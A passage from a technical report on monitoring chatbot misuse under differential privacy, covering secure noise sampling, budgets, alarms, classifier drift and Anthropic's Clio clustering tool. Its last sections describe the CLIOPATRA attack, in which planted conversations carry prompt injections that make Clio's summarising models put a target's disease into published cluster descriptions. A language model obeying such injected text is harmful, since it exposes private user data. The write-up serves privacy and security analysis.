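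The parties then have to turn fair bits into noise with the right distribution. For a count, they can use geometric noise, the whole-number version of Laplace noise. They toss biased coins and count the tails before the first head, then toss a fair coin for the sign. At ε = 1, the first biased coin lands heads with probability 46.2%, and each later one with probability $1-e^{-1}$, or 63.2%. If the biased coins were all alike, zero would come up twice as often as the guarantee allows, because +0 and −0 are the same number.

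| Coins up to the first head | Noise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 46.2% |
| Tails, heads | +1 or −1 | 17.0% each |
| Tails, tails, heads | +2 or −2 | 6.3% each |
| Tails, tails, tails, heads | +3 or −3 | 2.3% each |

Suppose the coins give tails, tails, heads and the sign is minus. The noise is −2, and a true count of 11,798 becomes 11,796. If the classifier had not flagged Alice, the true count would have been 11,797, and the same answer would have required noise of −1. Noise of −1 is 2.72 times as likely as noise of −2, which is the limit for ε = 1. The probabilities of any two neighbouring noise values differ by this same factor. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.36, slightly below the 1.41 of Laplace noise.

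To make a coin that lands heads 63.2% of the time, the parties write 0.632 in binary, which begins 0.101, and compare its digits with fair random bits until one differs. If the random bits are 1, 0, 0, the first difference is in the third place, where the random bit is smaller, so the coin lands heads. The first difference appears after two bits on average, but the parties can't stop comparing there, or stop tossing coins after the first head, because anyone who saw when they stopped would learn something about the noise. They have to process a fixed number of coins and bits every time and find the first head while the results stay secret-shared.

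That fixed number limits how large the noise can be. With 40 coins at ε = 1, the chance that all of them land tails is less than one in $10^{17}$. At ε = 0.1, heads are much rarer, and all 40 coins land tails about 2% of the time. The noise would often be at its maximum of 40, and an answer at the edge of the possible range could prove that Alice was flagged. The designer would need about 185 coins to bring the chance of all tails below one in 100 million. A reviewer should check that there are enough coins for the chosen ε.

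Dwork and colleagues found a way to use far fewer. They generate the number of tails directly as a binary number, one digit at a time. The digits turn out to be independent of each other, and the digit worth $2^i$ is 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon 2^i}}.$$

At ε = 1, the binary digits worth 1, 2 and 4 are 1 with probabilities of 26.9%, 11.9% and 1.8%. The number 5, which has ones in the digits worth 1 and 4, is then as likely as five tails followed by a head from a coin that lands heads 63.2% of the time. At ε = 0.1, eight digits cover every number up to 255, and larger numbers would occur less than once in 100 billion draws. The parties can make two such numbers and subtract one from the other, which gives noise with the right distribution on both sides of zero from 16 biased coins instead of 185.

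The original protocol works only if fewer than a third of the participants break the rules, so with two or three computing parties, none can. Later designs tolerate more cheating and need less computation. In Fu and Wang's comparison, methods that build noise from coins in this way were the most efficient when the protocol had to be secure against malicious parties, while having each party add its own noise was much faster if everyone followed the rules.

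### Why whole numbers suit MPC

The shares of a count are whole numbers modulo a fixed number, so the parties can add whole-number noise without converting it. Generating this noise from coin flips also takes only comparisons and additions. Laplace noise can fall between whole numbers, and the usual way to draw it uses a logarithm, which the parties can only approximate through a long calculation on shares.

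In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, Fu and Wang (2026) found that two parties on a network with delays of up to 100 milliseconds needed about 19 seconds to draw one Laplace value using a logarithm and 61 seconds to draw one Gaussian value. The common practice of drawing standard noise and scaling it to the required size can also reveal the data through rounding. Their alternative draws a whole number from biased coins and places the decimal point afterwards. The coins are independent, so the parties can toss them all at once and avoid most of the waiting for messages, which made this method between 190 and 1,317 times as fast as the one using a logarithm.

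### What one noise value costs

In *Practical Two-party Computational Differential Privacy with Active Security* (2025), Meisingseth, Rechberger and Schmid built a two-party version with malicious security, which they call active security. It uses the coin-counting method from the table above. Both parties submit random bits, which the computation combines with XOR and uses to make the biased coins. It then finds the first head, converts the result into shares modulo a larger number, adds this noise to the answer, and reveals only the sum.

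The security level sets both the number of coins and the number of bits per coin. At level 40 the parties need 1,601 random bits for one noise value, and at level 128 they need 16,385. The table gives the time per value in seconds, and the batch columns show this time when the parties make 1,000 values together.

| Network | Level 40, one value | Level 40, in a batch | Level 128, one value | Level 128, in a batch |
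|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast local network | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 1 gigabit per second, 1 ms delay | 0.43 | 0.070 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| 100 megabits per second, 100 ms delay | 32 | 0.58 | 126 | 3.6 |

The range that Meisingseth and colleagues highlight, 0.035 to 3.5 seconds, applies to noise values generated in batches. A provider that publishes a single count each week would wait up to two minutes for its noise if the parties were on different continents. A provider that publishes counts for three categories in 100 countries needs 300 noise values, and even a full batch of 1,000 takes only an hour at the slowest setting. The parties can generate the noise before the data arrive because they need to know only the sensitivity and ε. The time doesn't depend on the number of users.

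*CoVault* reports that adding noise takes a few milliseconds. The difference comes mostly from network delay. In the protocol that Meisingseth and colleagues use, the parties must exchange messages at many successive steps. On the slow network, 32 seconds equals about 320 delays of 100 milliseconds. CoVault's garbled circuits need only a few exchanges however long the computation is, and its two parties are in the same data centre.

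A rough estimate suggests that even jointly drawn noise could take only a few milliseconds. Turning 1,601 random bits into one noise value takes about 3,300 AND gates, the most resource-intensive operations in a garbled circuit. At the usual 32 bytes per gate, that is about 100 kilobytes, which would take 0.3 milliseconds at the rate De Viti and colleagues measured between a pair of cores. They measured that rate with DualEx. AG2PC is slower, but noise would still take only a tiny part of a query that runs for hours.

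### A guarantee against feasible attackers

The definition of differential privacy puts no limit on an attacker's computing power. An observer who sees only the published count can't remove the noise, however powerful their computer, as long as the random bits were truly random. The computing parties also hold the encrypted messages they exchanged, and someone who could break the encryption could use them to rebuild the flags and the noise.

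With two parties, a designer has to assume that an attacker's computing power is limited. Meisingseth and colleagues point out that no general method of two-party computation can withstand both unlimited computing power and a party that breaks the rules. With more parties and enough honest ones, secret sharing can provide unconditional protection. But Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee still depends on limited computing power if the parties rely on encryption to keep their messages private.

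The weaker guarantee is called computational differential privacy. Meisingseth and colleagues define it by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one, in which the trustworthy outsider from the definition of MPC also adds the noise. An attacker with feasible computing power must be unable to tell the two protocols apart, even if other protocols are running at the same time, and everything a corrupt party sees in the imaginary one must satisfy ordinary differential privacy. A party in the real protocol then can't learn more about Alice than ε allows, unless it can do a computation that nobody can do in practice.

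An older definition required the real noise to match the imaginary noise exactly. This ruled out the usual kinds of noise, because a fixed number of fair coin tosses can't produce a probability such as $1-e^{-1}$ exactly. Another older definition required only that a corrupt party's view be almost as likely with or without one person's data, so it didn't guarantee that the published answer is correct. The new definition covers correctness too and allows differences too small for a feasible attacker to notice. Because it allows these differences, Meisingseth and colleagues can state their guarantee with δ = 0 even though the coins are slightly inexact. Other designers would include the same error in δ, so two systems with different stated values of δ may be equally strong.

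Even the imaginary version lets a corrupt party see the answer first and then withhold it from the other. A party that disliked a high fraud count could claim a technical fault and ask for another run. With noise of 1.4, a rerun would barely lower the count, but each rerun with fresh noise releases another answer about the same users and uses more of the privacy budget. CoVault prevents a party from deciding whether to force a rerun based on the answer, because neither computing party sees it.

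A guarantee that depends on encryption can also expire. Someone could copy the parties' messages today and decrypt them in 20 years, though the published counts would still have their noise. CoVault assumes that data is kept only for periods short enough that the keys stay secure. Deleting shares on time helps, but it doesn't remove copies an eavesdropper has already made.

### What a leaked bit does to ε

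The one-bit leak in DualEx weakens the guarantee in a different way, because a corrupt party can exploit it with ordinary computing power. If the party asks whether the classifier flagged Alice, the answer reveals with certainty which of the two versions of the data is the real one. No finite ε allows this, so δ would have to be 1.

The question can expose Alice without mentioning her. Suppose a corrupt party knows every other user's flag, so it knows the true count is either 11,797 or 11,798, and the published count is 11,796. The party asks whether the noise was even. If it was, the true count is also even, so it must be 11,798 and Alice was flagged. Even if the parties drew the noise perfectly and nobody knows its value, learning this one bit about it removes all the protection it gave her.

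The risk of discovery may not deter such a party, which can prepare a computation that goes wrong only if Alice has a flag. About 99.9% of users don't have one, so for a randomly chosen user the attack almost always goes unnoticed and confirms that the person has no flag. The party could test 100 users at once with only about an 11% chance of discovery. It would be discovered only if one of them had a flag, and by then it would have learned that too.

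Limiting the chance of a leak still leaves that chance as part of δ. If a leak succeeded once in a million runs, δ would be at least one in a million, which is too high for 10 million users. Restricting the permitted questions is more promising, but only if it rules out every question whose answer can depend on one person's flag or on the noise.

A provider that uses DualEx can therefore claim ε = 1 against analysts and the public, and computational differential privacy against a computing party that follows the rules. It can't claim either against a party that cheats, which is another reason to accept the overhead of a protocol without the leak.

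## Detecting a rise in misuse within a privacy budget

A single weekly count at ε = 1 is almost exact, but a year of them adds up to ε = 52 for a user who is active every week, which is almost no privacy guarantee. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's flags and wants to know whether the classifier flagged Alice every week. If it did, her flags raise the sum of the year's counts by 52, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only about 10.

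### Adding up a year of answers

The rule that ε values add up is called basic composition. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves it by multiplying the probabilities of independent answers, each of which one person's data can change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. To keep $k$ answers within a total of ε, the provider gives each answer ε/k. The Laplace noise then has a scale of $k/\varepsilon$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,k/\varepsilon$. With a yearly budget of 1 and 52 weekly counts, the standard deviation is about 74.

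Because every week gets the same share of the budget, the guarantee covers any 52 consecutive weeks. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes this protection, called w-event privacy, as a compromise between hiding one event and hiding a user's whole history. Over three years, a user's total privacy loss can still reach ε = 3.

Basic composition can't be improved if δ is zero. But Steinke points out that the full privacy loss occurs only if the noise is positive in all 52 weeks, which has a probability of $2^{-52}$, or about one in 4.5 quadrillion. A designer who accepts a small δ can ignore such outcomes. This is the idea behind advanced composition, which Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give as

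$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The first term grows with the square root of the number of answers, and the second is tiny when ε is small. When ε is large, the formula gives a worse bound than simply adding the ε values. For 52 answers at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, it gives a total of 133, while addition gives 52. At this δ, advanced composition helps only if there are more than about 37 answers and each has a small ε. In the comparisons in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), advanced composition gave a total ε about 30–40% above the optimum.

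Gaussian noise works better when there are many answers. Its privacy losses also follow a bell curve, so a designer can add them up exactly. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each count for a yearly ε of 1, with δ = 10⁻⁸ in the last two columns.

| Answers per year about the same users | Laplace, basic composition | Laplace, advanced composition | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
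| 12 (monthly) | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| 52 (weekly) | 74 | 64 | 37 |
| 156 (weekly, three categories) | 221 | 110 | 64 |
| 365 (daily) | 516 | 168 | 97 |

A provider should therefore use basic composition if it publishes monthly but not if it publishes daily. Gaussian noise would halve the error for weekly counts, but the rest of the example keeps the Laplace noise of 74, which needs no δ.

### Common misuse and rare misuse

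The classifier flags about 11,800 users in an ordinary week. If users behave independently, that count has a standard deviation of about 109, its square root. Privacy noise, with a standard deviation of 74, raises this to 131. The difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of about 186. A doubling of fraud adds 1,800 flags, so an analyst will see it at once, even though the privacy guarantee now covers a user's whole year.

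The same noise makes the count for a rare category unreliable. Suppose 30 people a week ask the chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and the classifier makes no mistakes. The published figure could easily be 100 or −40. If the number doubles to 60, the rise is less than a third of the noise in the difference between two weeks. The analyst would need to average about 48 weeks on each side of the change for the rise to be twice the noise. With Gaussian noise, it would still take about 12 weeks on each side.

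Giving this category more of the budget doesn't solve the problem. To bring the weekly noise down to 5, the provider would need a yearly ε of about 15 for this one count, and Near and Darais doubt that values in that range always give meaningful protection. The provider could instead publish quarterly. The four counts, each including a user at most once, would have noise of 5.7, and a doubling would probably show. But the provider might then learn of a surge in weapons requests three months late.

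### Counts by country, language and product

Breaking the fraud count down by country uses no extra privacy budget if each user belongs to exactly one country. Henzinger and Safavi's *Securing Dynamic Data* illustrates this rule, called parallel composition, with schools that each publish private statistics about their own pupils. No pupil appears in two schools' figures, so the privacy losses don't accumulate. Applying the rule here assumes that a user's country is fixed and not secret. If changing one user's record could move them from France to Spain, it would alter two counts, and the noise would have to double.

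However, each country's count gets the full noise of 74, however few users it has.

| Count | Flags in an ordinary week | Extra flags if misuse doubles | Typical variation between two weeks | Rise divided by variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, fraud | 11,800 | 1,800 | 186 | 9.7 |
| Country with 20% of users, fraud | 2,360 | 360 | 125 | 2.9 |
| Country with 1% of users, fraud | 118 | 18 | 105 | 0.2 |
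| All users, rare category | 30 | 30 | 104 | 0.3 |

Privacy loss does add up across several breakdowns, because each user appears in the country, language and product tables. Publishing all three every week means 156 answers a year and noise of 221. Someone who uses both the chat app and a coding tool also counts in two rows of the product table, unless the provider assigns each user to a single product.

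One large table of every combination avoids this, because each user falls in exactly one cell, but its counts would be mostly noise. With 100 countries, 20 languages and four products, the table has 8,000 cells, each with about 1.5 flags and noise of 74. Adding up the 80 cells for one country gives a total with noise of about 660. The provider should decide in advance which few totals it needs and use its privacy budget to query those directly.

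### Running totals with a tree

A provider might also want a running total, such as the number of flags since January. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) and independent work by Chan, Shi and Song showed how to update such a total many times with little noise. For now, we assume the guarantee has to cover only one week of one user's data, at ε = 1.

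Henzinger and Safavi start from two simple methods. In the first, the parties add fresh noise to the running total every week. A flag from January affects all 52 totals, so each total needs noise of 74. In the second, the parties add noise to each week's count, and the analyst adds up the noisy counts. A flag affects only one count, so each count needs noise of 1.4, which accumulates to about 10 in the total by December.

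The tree method adds noise to the totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. Blocks of the same length don't overlap, so each week falls in at most six blocks, and the noise in each block's total has a scale of 6 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. To get the total for the first 47 weeks, the analyst adds the totals for weeks 1–32, 33–40, 41–44, 45–46 and 47. The result contains five noise values instead of 47, and its error has a standard deviation of about 19.

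For a year of weekly counts, the tree's error is larger than the error of 10 from the simple method of adding up the noisy weekly counts. In its original form, the tree matches the simple method's accuracy only after about 1,000 updates. With hourly updates for a year, the tree's error is at most about 71, compared with 132 for the simple method.

Later versions of the tree have much less error. The subtraction trick treats the first 31 weeks as a block of 32 minus one week, which needs two noise values instead of five. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (Arkhipov and Kalinin, 2026) uses a computer search to replace whole blocks with good weighted combinations of weeks. This reduces the squared error to a 25th of the original tree's, and the error itself to a fifth. The paper's formula suggests an error of about 4 for 52 weeks,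 though it is precise only for much longer series. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method can make the largest error grow more slowly than the tree's as updates accumulate, so only constant factors are left to improve.

All these noise figures are for hiding one user's activity in a single week. Dwork and colleagues considered a website where people check whether they have flu symptoms, which most would visit once. They warned that the assumption of a single visit doesn't hold for a search engine, and it doesn't hold for a chatbot either. A user whom the classifier flags every week changes every block, by up to 284 in total, so hiding that user's activity for the year would require noise of about 400 per block. Publishing separate weekly counts is better because it requires noise of only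 74 per count.

The tree, or even simple weekly noise, becomes attractive again if each user can count only once a year. The provider could count each user only in the first week the classifier flags them. Changing one user's record would then alter at most two weekly counts, by one each, so noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 protects the whole year. A rise from 30 to 60 newly flagged users a week in a rare category would be visible with that little noise.

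To count each user only once a year without keeping a list of flagged users, the computing parties can store a secret-shared bit for each user that records whether that user has already been counted. This means they can no longer delete every share after computing the weekly total. The count also misses users who continue their misuse after being counted, and it jumps each January, when every user can be counted again. *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (Zhang, Doroshenko et al., 2023) describes a large-scale Google system that uses related methods to continually update counts for Google Shopping, with a privacy guarantee for each user and at least 16 times less error than the alternatives tested.

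### An alarm that answers yes or no

If the provider mainly wants to know when something is wrong, it doesn't need to publish a figure every week. The sparse vector technique checks each week's count against a threshold and releases only "above" or "below", and a whole year of "below" uses no more of the privacy budget than one answer.

With a yearly budget of 1 and one permitted alarm, it works as follows:

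1. At the start of the year, the computing parties jointly draw Laplace noise with a scale of 2 and add it to the threshold. They keep the result secret-shared all year.
2. Each week they draw fresh noise with a scale of 4 and add it to the count.
3. They compare the two inside the joint computation and release only the result.
4. After the first "above", they stop.

The quiet weeks together use only ε = ½ of the privacy budget, whether there are 5 or 50, because they all use the same secret threshold. If the classifier had flagged Alice in different weeks, each week's count would have changed by at most 1. Raising the threshold by 1 would make up for this in every week at once, and noise one unit higher is less likely by a factor of at most $e^{1/2}$. An "above" result uses the other half of the budget. The guarantee covers Alice's whole year, even if the classifier flagged her every week.

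The weekly and threshold noise together have a standard deviation of 6.3, compared with 74 for published counts. Lyu and colleagues show how to divide the budget more efficiently between the two kinds of noise, but with one alarm this lowers the standard deviation only to 5.9.

Lyu and colleagues examined five earlier versions of the technique and found that four did not provide the privacy claimed for them. Three of those four were not differentially private for any finite ε. One published the noisy count that had triggered the alarm, which reveals information about the secret threshold. Others placed no limit on the number of alarms. A provider that wants to know the size of a surge has to reserve part of the budget for it and release the count with fresh noise.

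An attacker could also exploit the limit on alarms. Someone with a few dozen accounts could trigger the alarm in January by sending messages that look like weapons requests, which would leave the provider without an alarm until the following year. Allowing three alarms makes this attack harder but roughly doubles the noise, to 13.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the provider raises an alarm whenever the published fraud count exceeds 12,200, which is 400 above normal. The table is based on assumed values of 109 for chance variation and 74 for privacy noise.

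| Rise in fraud | Extra flags | Alarm in the first week | Alarm within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 180 | 5% | 17% |
| 25% | 450 | 65% | 99% |
| 50% | 900 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

False alarms occur about once in ten years. Without privacy noise, a threshold of about 313 flags above normal would have given the same rate. The privacy guarantee therefore raises the threshold by 87 flags, the number that a 5% rise in fraud would add.

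Real counts will vary by more than 109 because holidays, news stories and new features affect many users at once. A provider should therefore set the threshold from its own past counts. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for monitors of safety classifiers. It estimates the normal rate from a period without drift, simulates many periods while allowing for uncertainty in that rate, and accepts only thresholds that rarely cause a false alarm.

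Watching many slices requires higher thresholds. Checking 100 countries every week means 5,200 comparisons a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year near 10%, the system would have to wait until a small country's count rose by about 530 flags before raising an alarm. In a country with 1% of users, a rise that large would mean roughly thirty times as much fraud as usual.

The table also shows that a threshold on single weeks is poor at finding a small but lasting rise. A standard remedy is CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each week the analyst takes the excess over the normal count, subtracts an allowance of 90, and adds the result to a running score that can't fall below zero. If the published counts are 11,990, 12,050 and 11,900, the excesses are 190, 250 and 100, and the score goes from 100 to 260 to 270. With an alarm at about 440, false alarms are again roughly ten years apart, but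 the analyst would notice a 10% rise after about six weeks on average, compared with 22 for the single-week rule. CUSUM needs only the published counts, so it uses no more of the privacy budget.

Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, designed a version that releases only the alarm, not the score. Like the sparse vector technique, it adds noise to the threshold once and to the score at every step. They prove that when false alarms are very rare and ε is at least twice the most that one data point can change the score, privacy adds almost no delay. For smaller ε, their bound on the delay grows in proportion to 1/ε. But their guarantee protects only a single data point, so a provider couldn't use it as it stands to hide a user's activity over a year.

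The sparse vector technique makes an alarm possible for the rare category of 30 users. With a threshold of 60, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 5% a year. If the true number doubles to 60, the alarm has about a 50% chance of going off in the first week and about a 91% chance of going off within four weeks. The provider must already know that 30 is normal, either by spending some of the privacy budget or by using an earlier year's count. A category with three users would still have to grow about tenfold to be detected. No threshold can reliably reveal the first person who asks for help with a weapon, because differential privacy is designed to hide any one person's presence.

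These figures also assume a perfect classifier. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, 10,000 innocent users would be flagged along with the 30 real ones, and chance variation of 100 would hide any rise. To keep false flags from outnumbering true ones, the classifier could wrongly flag only three users in a million. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) faced a milder form of this problem when searching police crash reports for pregnant women, where about one report in a thousand was relevant. It corrected for classifier errors only within a group of reports selected by an initial search, where relevant cases were about a thousand times as common. A provider could similarly use a second, more careful classifier on the few conversations that a first one flags, though it would still miss whatever the first one missed.

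### When the classifier changes

An alarm means that the number of flags has risen, which can happen without a rise in fraud. For example, the false-flag rate might drift from 0.10% to 0.12% because a wave of scams is in the news and worried people ask the chatbot about suspicious messages.

| | Ordinary week | Fraud doubles | False-flag rate rises to 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
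| False flags | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 11,800 | 13,600 | 13,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 26% | 13% |

The drift raises the total by slightly more than a doubling of fraud would. If the provider corrects the count with the old error rates, it will estimate about 4,200 fraudsters instead of 2,000. More privacy budget wouldn't help, because the published count is right and the mistake comes from the old error rates.

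The last row of the table suggests the best check, which is to review a random sample of flagged users. A sample of 400 gives an estimate accurate to about two percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 26% from 13%. Human review can change such estimates a great deal. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs* (2026), a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, but adjusting for the errors reviewers found reduced this to 5.0%.

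The review involves reading private chats, so the provider should do it only after an alarm. But the provider has to choose the sample before its server deletes the week's unshared flags. One solution is to encrypt and set aside the conversations of 400 flagged users each week, then delete them unread if no alarm follows.

The provider can also rerun the classifier on a fixed set of old, labelled conversations, which takes less reading. If it now flags more of them, the software has changed. Otherwise, the rise in flags could still come from a change in what innocent users write about, which an old test set can't reveal. Before replacing a classifier, the provider should run both versions side by side for a few weeks. It should also remeasure the classifier's error rates when the chatbot model changes, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing old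 rates assumes the classifier judges both models' output equally well.

An analyst can detect drift from the counts alone by using a comparison group. Suppose fraud is very rare among 2 million long-standing accounts. The drift would add about 400 flags in this group, more than three times the typical variation between two weeks, while fraud would add almost none even if it doubled. Counting this group separately from all other users uses no extra privacy budget because nobody belongs to both groups. The comparison could fail if long-standing users worry about scams less often than new users do.

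A second, independent classifier also helps check whether a rise is real. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that a chatbot's replies had changed over four weeks. When a different company's model relabeled the raw conversations without seeing the first labels, the same weekly rise appeared. The researchers also tested whether users had begun to bring different problems to the chatbot. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence for a fraud count, because both may mistake a worried victim for a scammer.

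Drift can also hide a real rise. If fraudsters learn to phrase their requests more innocently and the catch rate falls from 90% to 45% while their number doubles, the true flags stay at 1,800 and the count triggers no alert. Reviewing flagged users won't reveal the change. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of AI agents that reported no faults in a batch that contained some, and no formula could recover the true rate from a count of zero. A provider can have its own testers regularly imitate the newest fraud methods and record how many of their test accounts the classifier flags. This measures the catch rate without anyone reading users' chats, but only for methods the testers already know.

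## Finding kinds of misuse that nobody listed in advance

If people start to misuse the chatbot in a way that has no category, every weekly count stays flat. Some misuse can't trigger a flag because it is visible only across multiple accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts using its chatbot, Claude, to write spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that looked at one user's week would have had nothing to flag.

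To find kinds of misuse that nobody listed in advance, providers group similar conversations and have a language model describe each group. Anthropic does this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio.

### How Clio groups conversations

In Clio, a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, in a sentence or two. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers. K-means, a standard method, then sorts the lists into clusters of similar answers. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

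Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested *Clio* on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio protects privacy in four layers. It instructs both the first model and the model that describes the clusters to leave out private details. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. When Anthropic tested the whole system on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy because they considered it hard to apply to free text.

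Clio is poorly suited to finding rare misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in the running example, the 10 million users have 20 conversations each per week, and the 2,000 fraudsters have three fraudulent ones each. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain seven or eight of the fraudulent ones, too few to form a cluster. Running Clio on all 200 million conversations would cost about $98,000 a week at the 2024 price. Filtering the conversations first is cheaper. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, and ran Clio only on those.

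### What Anthropic found, and the protections it turned off

Clio also led Anthropic to a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and to others that resold access to Claude. Because Clio compares meaning rather than wording, it found several of these operations that a search for matching text would have missed. In the election runs, most of the activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

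Clio can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also showed that the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. A provider could use the same comparison to learn which innocent conversations inflate its fraud count, although this relies on the model's ratings being right.

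For this safety work, Anthropic turned off two of the four protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and staff could trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic limited these results to a small number of authorised people, some of whom could then read the flagged conversations. It did not ban accounts on the basis of a cluster alone. When Anthropic uses the tool for research, all four protections apply and, according to its help pages, employees have no access to raw conversations. If a research run turns up misuse, the safety team receives only the aggregated results.

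A provider that uses Clio to look for misuse therefore shouldn't assume that it also gets Clio's privacy protections. The spam network formed a large cluster, but a smaller network might have fallen below the minimum cluster size. Even for the large cluster, Anthropic could ban the accounts only because it could identify them.

### Planting conversations to expose someone's illness

Even with all four protections on, Clio may reveal what one person wrote. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) rebuilt Clio from its published prompts and attacked their copy.

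The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person mentioned to the chatbot. The attacker opens accounts and plants conversations about a patient who matches this description, so that Clio groups them with the target's conversation. The planted conversations also contain prompt injections aimed at Clio's models. The attacker words these to survive the first summary and then make the second model include any medical history in the cluster's description. The attacker waits for Clio's results to be published, finds the description that matches the target and reads off the disease.

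The minimum cluster size helps the attacker. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. The cluster then appears only if someone else's conversation is added to it, and that conversation is probably the target's. The minimum was meant to hide each person among at least 49 others, but here the attacker planted all 49.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic patients, each with one of 47 diseases, and mixed each patient's conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right disease 22% of the time. The table shows how much better the attack did with four families of language models running Clio. In the table's last two columns, the attacker answers only when a matching description has appeared.

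| Models running Clio | Planted chats joined the target's | Right disease, attacker always answers | Attacker answers only when confident | Share of confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen. Anthropic runs Clio on Claude, so the last row is the relevant one. The 17% in that row is more worrying than the 39%, because a confident attacker was right about all 17 people. An attacker who always answers is wrong more often than right and can't tell which answers to trust. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the 17% rose to 26%.

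Some of the leak occurred before any attack, because the small Claude model that wrote the first summaries left the disease in 49% of them and the person's age in 22%. Across the four model families, the attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters when the attacker knew five symptoms, and the final privacy check passed all of them. The checking model gave more than half of them the top score, partly because it treated age, gender and common illnesses as too general to identify anyone. A stronger checking model did no better. The checker is given only the description, but whether "a man of 47 with lung cancer" identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows.

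A stealthier version made the description look like a harmless request for help with a paper, usually with no mention of the patient's age or symptoms. With Claude, this version worked about as often as the original. In another test, the attacker extracted secret access keys from 56 of 100 programming conversations, although the researchers had made this easier by having the users ask the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly.

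The attack becomes much less effective as Clio processes more conversations. With Claude and five known symptoms, it confidently exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At the largest size, the average gain over guessing was close to zero, but the attacker still learned the diseases of two of the 100 targets with certainty. With so few targets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

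### Whether the attack would work on the real Clio

Annamalai and colleagues list several limits of their study. The targets were synthetic, the attacker knew which models Clio used, and each run aimed at only one person. When they reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

Anthropic gave a fuller answer in August 2026, after letting three outside research groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that planting conversations is possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward. Attackers would have to plant them without knowing when the study would take place or what questions it would cover. The conversations would then have to be selected by random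 sampling and get past automated and human review.

Sampling is a serious obstacle for the attacker. If the study draws 250,000 of 200 million weekly conversations, it includes one in 800, so an attacker would have to plant about 39,000 to get 49 into the sample. The target's conversation also has only a one in 800 chance of being sampled. If the attack works for 2% of sampled targets, the chance of exposing a particular person is about one in 40,000 per study.

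Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. The team identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially as a result. Annamalai and colleagues object that this doesn't rule out their attack. The team worked only from existing results, so the audit couldn't test what happens when someone plants conversations beforehand. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know a study's design early enough to do so. Annamalai and colleagues also cite reports that malicious users already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

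The attack is therefore unlikely to expose a chosen person in one of Anthropic's research samples, mostly because the sample is random and its dates are secret. The four layers that Anthropic designed to protect privacy contribute much less. A provider that clustered every conversation each week and published the results would lose the protection of sampling.

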